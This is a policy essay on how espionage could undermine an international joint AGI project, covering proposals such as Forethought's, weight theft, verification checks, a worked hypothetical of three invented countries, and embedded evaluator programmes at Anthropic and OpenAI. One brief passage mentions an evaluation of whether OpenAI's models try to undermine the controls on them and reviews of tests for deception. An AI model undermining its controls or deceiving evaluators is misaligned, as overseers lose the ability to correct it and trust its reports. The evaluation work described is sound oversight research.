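Many supporters of a joint project take CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, suggested a "CERN for AI" at a Geneva summit in 2017, according to GCSP, a security policy centre there. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would have been the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Some company leaders also like the idea of working together. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI came close, according to the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

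Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative note, sets out the most concrete recent plan. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, through which governments jointly ran communications satellites from the 1960s. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share sensitive information, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Members would ban the largest training runs outside the project and hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to do the work. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes.

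Forethought's reasons for its proposed security measures don't cover an ally who stays in the joint project and quietly copies from it. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. The leaders of every founding country would also have kill switches for the data centres. These measures guard against the United States seizing the whole project. Forethought also wants very strong security to keep non-members from stealing the weights, and it concedes that involving more countries could make secrets harder to protect.

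The choice of founders could make this worse. When the United States needed foreigners to run its listening equipment in Baghdad in 1998, in practice it accepted them only from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Germany or Japan would be joining a project in which five of the nine founders already routinely shared secrets with each other. They might reasonably wonder whether something a British engineer told London would reach Washington before it reached them.

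*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership without the United States or China. It warns of foreign spying, since countries that rely on American or Chinese AI could have their data copied, and recommends using as few computers as possible in non-member states. But its case for pooling chips, researchers and data rests on the members' common interests and doesn't discuss what one member might take from another. The partnership would also try to attract home some of the leading researchers who now work abroad. Of the 100 most cited, the paper counts 87 who come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Some of those who returned would know the secrets of American companies, which would give American intelligence a reason to take an interest in the new laboratory.

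A European plan from the think tank CFG recommends "multi-level security" and rigorous screening of private companies that help to pay for a CERN for AI. Its recommendations describe partner countries outside the EU only as "like-minded". The United States hid antennas in UNSCOM's camera system without telling Britain, even though Britain was a like-minded country.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines an inspectorate, called the International AI Agency, with an American-led project in which allies would carry out the most advanced training runs. Its conclusion presents these as ways to assure governments that AI does not threaten their security, but does not mention the risk that inspectors might pass on what they see. China would have good reason to raise this risk, because many of the best-qualified inspectors entering its laboratories would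 probably come from the countries running the allied project.

These proposals are early sketches, and understandably they don't yet explain how to detect a spy. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage blamed the lack of real support for a CERN for AI mainly on the absence of a detailed plan. He also thought sceptical outsiders need to be able to verify that an AI system is safe without compromising its security. But rules on spying are much easier to agree on before anyone has been caught, and UNSCOM started work without any rules to protect Iraq's secrets.

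### What a spy could take

The weights are the most obvious target, because whoever copies them has the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over two hours.

Training methods are harder to value, but companies guard them closely. They include how to choose the data, which experiments failed, and how to keep a huge training run from going wrong. An engineer can learn much of this on the job and take it home without copying a file. Someone who understands the methods can build the next model, while a thief with only the weights has one that will soon be out of date.

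An inspectorate's staff would have access to national laboratories that few outsiders get. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that OpenAI has promised its outside assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and the systems that monitor them. Assessors need much of this to judge whether a model is safe, but a foreign government could use it to estimate how far ahead the laboratory was or to find gaps in its monitoring.

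Intelligence services would also want some of an advanced model's discoveries. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and withheld their methods. They said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

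Until everyone has moved to the new standards, a codebreaking service that understood such a weakness might be able to read messages that other countries thought were safe. Nothing in the statement suggests that Washington has used the findings this way. It has urged everyone to switch, which will make the weaknesses less useful to eavesdroppers. But the NSA, which decoded the calls of Saddam's bodyguards, provided the advice on how to switch.

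The two American companies unsurprisingly told the American government first. In a joint project under Forethought's plan, an American company might make the same discovery in an American data centre, and its staff might call Washington before anyone told the other eight founders. A partner that feared being told late would want its own source in the data centre, even if it didn't want to steal anything.

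The partners would also disagree about what to publish. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in service. Anthropic described these attacks openly but kept the methods behind December's findings secret. A joint project would have to make the same choice, and every member's codebreakers would have views on what it should disclose.

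### A hypothetical case: three partners and one spy

Suppose three invented countries, Arcadia, Freedonia and Ruritania, build advanced AI together. Arcadia owns most of the data centres. Freedonia designs excellent chips but could not train a leading model alone. Ruritania has strong laboratories and enough chips to manage without the others if it had to.

Arcadia lends the project an engineer from its national laboratory. He copies notes on Ruritania's training methods and Freedonia's chip designs and passes them to Arcadia's intelligence service. After a year the project's security staff notice that he has been opening files he doesn't need, and he confesses.

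The inequality from the discussion of Iraq, B > p × L, shows what each government might do next. B is now the benefit of taking part, while p is still the chance of a leak and L the harm it would do. All the figures are invented. Before the arrest, each country puts p at 10 per cent. Afterwards, Freedonia and Ruritania raise it to 30 per cent because they suspect there are more spies. Arcadia raises it to 20 per cent because it expects the others to start spying on it.

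| Country | B | L | p × L before | p × L after | If it shares less | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcadia (caught spying) | $60bn | $100bn | $10bn | $20bn | No need | Stays |
| Freedonia | $40bn | $150bn | $15bn | $45bn | B is $25bn, p × L is $15bn | Restricts access |
| Ruritania | $30bn | $120bn | $12bn | $36bn | B is $8bn, p × L is $12bn | Leaves and starts a rival programme |

Arcadia stays, since it still gains far more than it risks. Full membership is no longer worthwhile for Freedonia, so it moves its chip designers out of the shared building and supplies finished chips without explaining how they work. A leak would then cost it only $50 billion, so its expected loss falls to $15 billion, less than the $25 billion it still gains.

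Ruritania considers doing the same. But its training methods were its main contribution, and if it withholds them, the others will give it little in return. Its benefit would fall to $8 billion, less than its expected loss of $12 billion. Because it has the laboratories and the chips, it leaves and builds its own AI.

Freedonia may later reverse its decision, because Ruritania takes its researchers and methods with it when it leaves, which makes the project worth less to the remaining members. If Freedonia's benefit from limited membership drops from $25 billion to below $15 billion, it will leave too. Arcadia would then have a national programme, at least one new competitor and no partners.

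Arcadia could have foreseen this and still chosen to spy. Before the affair, its net gain from the project was $50 billion, the benefit of $60 billion less an expected loss of $10 billion. If it thought there was a one in ten chance that its spy would be caught and the project would collapse, the expected cost of spying was only $5 billion. Spying would have seemed worthwhile for any secret worth more than that. Arcadia's intelligence service might have found it even more attractive, because the service would get the credit for the secret while the rest of the government bore the cost of losing the partners.

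The result also depends heavily on what investigators can establish. Ruritania's tipping point is 25 per cent, and Freedonia's is about 27. If the project could show convincingly that the engineer had worked alone and identify exactly which files he had copied, both partners might put the remaining risk at 20 per cent and stay as they were. Good records of who opened which file could save the partnership even after a real theft. The IAEA has not published an account of this kind explaining how its papers reached Iran.

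The calculation is cruder than a real decision would be. A government that feared for its survival might refuse to weigh a leak against the benefits of staying, and one that depended on Arcadia's army might stay even if the calculation favored leaving.

### Staff who work for the project

UNMOVIC addressed divided loyalties by employing its inspectors itself, and a joint AI project could do the same with its engineers. This would remove the most direct conflict, in which the people handling the secrets take a salary and orders from their home country. It would have made the Arcadian engineer harder to place, but an intelligence service could still recruit someone who already has the job.

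This remedy is harder to apply under Forethought's plan, because the engineers would work for private contractors. An American company must obey American law, and its staff may have to choose between the project's rules and a demand from their own government.

Vetting raises a similar problem. If each country vets its own citizens, its intelligence service can approve its own spy. If one country vets everybody, the others have to trust it, and it ends up with a file on every engineer. The project could have its own security office and let a second country object to an applicant, but this would be slow, and few people can do the work.

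Employees will also eventually return to their home countries, taking what they know with them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cool-off periods and disclosure of conflicts among its protocols for outside assessors. A joint project could similarly forbid its engineers from working for a national laboratory or intelligence service for, say, two years after leaving, which might be long enough for most training methods to become obsolete. But the ban wouldn't stop them from sharing what they know in conversation, and a strict one would discourage good people from joining.

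CERN's founding convention gives it the privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental organisation, which Chatham House sees as an advantage because they insulate CERN from political pressure. Similar immunities would be useful to an AI project if a host government wanted to search its offices or threaten its staff, but they could also shelter a spy. The project's founding treaty could require it to lift immunity from anyone accused of passing on secrets, but the country that had recruited the spy would be unlikely to prosecute its own agent.

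### A rule for who gets told

Blix's one-way rule, under which governments give inspectors intelligence but get none back, would suit an AI inspectorate fairly well, since governments could still tell it about a suspected secret data centre. But the inspectorate would have to report its conclusions, and a board made up of governments might press for the details behind them, as the IAEA's Board has done over Iran's uranium.

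The rule does not suit a joint laboratory, because the members pay for the research and are entitled to the results. They can, however, demand that everyone get the results at the same time. If a model found a weakness in widely used encryption, the project might have to inform all the members within the same hour, before anyone contacted a national agency. Members would then have less reason to plant a spy in the laboratory for fear of hearing late.

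Equal notice has drawbacks. Nine governments are more likely to leak a secret than one, and a secret that could help criminals might be safer with fewer people. The countries with the best codebreakers would also benefit most from the notice, however fairly the project sent out the messages. The engineers who made the discovery would know about it before any official notice. But the rule would at least make an early telephone call home a clear breach, which it was not at UNSCOM.

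### Equipment that everyone has examined

UNSCOM let the country that supplied its relay towers also install and maintain them. A joint project could instead let every member help design the security equipment and take samples apart. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a precedent for such cooperation between rivals, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways of checking that nuclear explosions stayed within an agreed limit. The paper suggests that countries could now work together on tools for verifying software, since all of them would gain from a common standard even while competing on AI.

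Such checks are stronger when the devices are chosen at random. Suppose the project buys ten identical network switches, and its members pick three at random to dismantle before they install the rest. If the supplier has bugged five of the ten, the chance of finding at least one bug is about 92 per cent. If it has bugged only one, the chance is 30 per cent. The method is therefore much better at deterring a supplier who wants to bug many devices than one who needs only a single bugged device in the right room.

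It also assumes that engineers can recognise a bug. Checking an AI chip, which contains billions of tiny switches, is much harder than taking apart a radio relay, and a software update can change what a device does after it has been approved. The project could not simply buy from a neutral supplier either. Forethought treats Nvidia, TSMC and ASML as critical suppliers of chips or the machines that make them, and each is based in a country with a strong interest in the result.

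Splitting the key to the weights among the founders would prevent any single government from unlocking a stolen copy. With nine founders and a two-thirds rule, six would have to agree. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the people who run the machines may be able to copy them then. Some chips can keep data encrypted until it is inside the processor, which helps if the partners trust the chip's maker.

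### Checks that answer only yes or no

Arms control specialists have worked for decades on how to confirm something without seeing it. To check that a sealed container holds a real nuclear warhead, an inspector has to measure the radiation, but a full measurement could reveal the design. One answer is an "information barrier", in which a computer inside a sealed box compares the measurement with an agreed standard and lights a green or red lamp. The inspector sees only the lamp. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this from 1996 to 2002. Britain and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, later built a prototype together.

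Both sides have to trust the box, but the warhead's owner may fear that it stores the measurement, and the inspector may fear that the owner has rigged it to show green. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that leaves no revealing measurement to steal. It uses a row of detectors, each of which counts the particles that reach it. If a real warhead would add n counts to a detector, the owner secretly loads that detector with N − n counts beforehand, where N is the same for the whole row. A real warhead then brings every detector up to N, apart from random noise, and the inspector sees a flat line that reveals nothing about the design. A fake leaves some detectors above or below N.

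The owner could still cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set to use on the suspect item and which on a warhead both sides already accept as real. An owner who has prepared one set for a fake is caught half the time. After five rounds, the chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32.

Some AI checks could work similarly. Standard software can turn a file of weights into a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one weight changes. A partner could use this to confirm that a data centre was running the model the members had approved, without receiving a copy. A sealed counter could confirm that a training run had stayed under an agreed size. In both cases the partner has to know that the fingerprint or count came from the right machine, because a dishonest operator could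 send the right fingerprint while running something else. Both checks therefore still need equipment that both sides have examined.

An inspector who can choose the questions freely could also learn a secret piece by piece, since twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. The partners would therefore have to fix the list of questions in advance.

A bigger difficulty is that no yes-or-no check exists for whether a model is safe. Physicists can agree on what plutonium looks like to a detector, but specialists examining the same AI company often disagree about what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the confidential evidence its evaluators saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it. Yes-or-no checks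 could verify a limit on size or show that nobody had swapped a model. They can't replace a person who reads the evidence, and they offer little protection against spying inside a joint laboratory, where the engineers need to work with the weights themselves.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies began letting such people in during the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had started to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use Anthropic's equipment. Anthropic's reasoning would be familiar to a weapons inspector. The company wants the public to be able to hold it to account, but some of the evidence could help malicious actors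 or is commercially sensitive, so outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation into whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter review of OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception.

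| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff |
| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
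| Other limits on publishing | None announced in the assessment | What employees say, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | That the company removed something, and whether findings depended on it | How removals affect the conclusions, and any refusal to confirm | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions mattered |

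METR's assessment shows how much a company may want to remove. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate reason, and METR was able to tell readers about the removal. But readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust. A government deciding whether to stay in a joint project would probably want to see more evidence, as Iran did when the IAEA said it had "conclusive evidence" and showed none.

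Transluce has a partial solution, because its complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where somebody outside the company's management will see all the evidence. In a joint project, the equivalent committee would probably consist of the member governments, so the full report on one country's laboratory would go to the governments that country wanted to keep its secrets from. The governments could instead appoint a few independent experts to read the report, but they would again face the problem of who employs and vets those experts.

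Some researchers think OpenAI's terms are too restrictive. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access. Von Arx said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was glad to see credible evaluators inside the company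 but thought the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable to an employee's.

Von Arx is right that conversations help evaluators find what they have missed. But narrow access limits what a dishonest evaluator could steal, and a state would probably insist on tighter terms for inspectors from a rival country than OpenAI did for a friendly nonprofit. The right to report each refusal is therefore the part of that arrangement most worth copying. If a laboratory turned down every request to see one group of computers, its partners would know to ask about those computers first.

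One clear advantage these evaluators have over UNSCOM's experts is that no government lent them. Nobody has produced evidence that any of them passed secrets to an intelligence service, but someone could still steal secrets from them. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models in March and run up charges on it. In May, the same attackers or others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, and it did not identify them. An evaluator that works with several rival companies is an attractive target, much as the IAEA was for Iran.

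### Would a little spying reassure the partners?

Some spying might help a joint project survive. Governments that can't see what their partners are doing tend to assume the worst. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a country that can watch its rival well enough from outside doesn't need inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such monitoring in 1972, when they promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of checking their arms treaties, which were mostly spy satellites.

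A joint AI project would need similar reassurance. Under Forethought's plan, members would promise not to train advanced models elsewhere, and each would worry that another was doing it anyway. Satellites can spot a large data centre and its power lines, and an informant in a finance ministry might know whether anyone had paid for one. If Arcadia looked hard for a secret Ruritanian programme and found nothing, it would have less reason to start its own.

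The argument is good for that kind of spying but weak for the loaned engineer. He might have been looking for signs that Ruritania was cheating, but Ruritania could not tell whether he was doing that or stealing its methods, just as Saddam could not tell whether an inspector was looking for missiles or studying his guards. Spying reassures only the government that does it, while its partners hear nothing until someone is caught, and then they are alarmed. The member states would do better to agree openly on what information each may collect, such as satellite pictures and data on power use and chip purchases, and to forbid recruiting project staff as spies.

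A more cynical version is that allies spy on each other all the time and their alliances survive. Germany remained a close American ally after reports in 2013 that the NSA had monitored Angela Merkel's telephone. In the inequality, p is already high for a government that assumes its partners are spying, so catching one changes little. That may well be true of telephone calls, but it is less reassuring when L is much larger, because a government that expected its most valuable technology to leak would not have joined.

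### One file with the whole prize in it

Some people doubt that the history of weapons inspections tells us much about AI, because a spy who copied a finished model's weights would hand over something much closer to a working product than a weapon design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets didn't test one until 1949 because they first had to produce the plutonium. Even so, his spying seriously damaged a partnership, as his arrest in 1950 set back British hopes of renewed nuclear cooperation with the United States. The theft of a model's weights might be over before anyone had decided how to respond, and expelling the spy wouldn't recover the secret.

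Members of a joint AI project would probably tolerate spying less than the IAEA's members have, because a partner may forgive the theft of a report but not of the model the project was set up to build. Preventing theft would also matter more than punishing it, since no penalty is likely to match the value of the most capable model in the world.

A country that stole the model would still need a great many chips to run it on a large scale. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. A small country with the weights could still use them for something dangerous, such as an attack on computer networks, but it couldn't run nearly as many copies as the project. The stolen model would also become outdated quickly, though how much that matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If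 a few months' lead turned out to be decisive, even a model that would soon be obsolete would be worth stealing.

Some of the most valuable secrets need no data centre. A mathematician could memorise the idea behind a cryptographic weakness and leave with it, and neither split keys nor bug-free equipment would prevent that. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, which suggests that such a secret may not stay exclusive for long. Until the secret became widely known, the project would depend on the loyalty of the people who had found it, and on each member's confidence that it would be told as soon as the others were.
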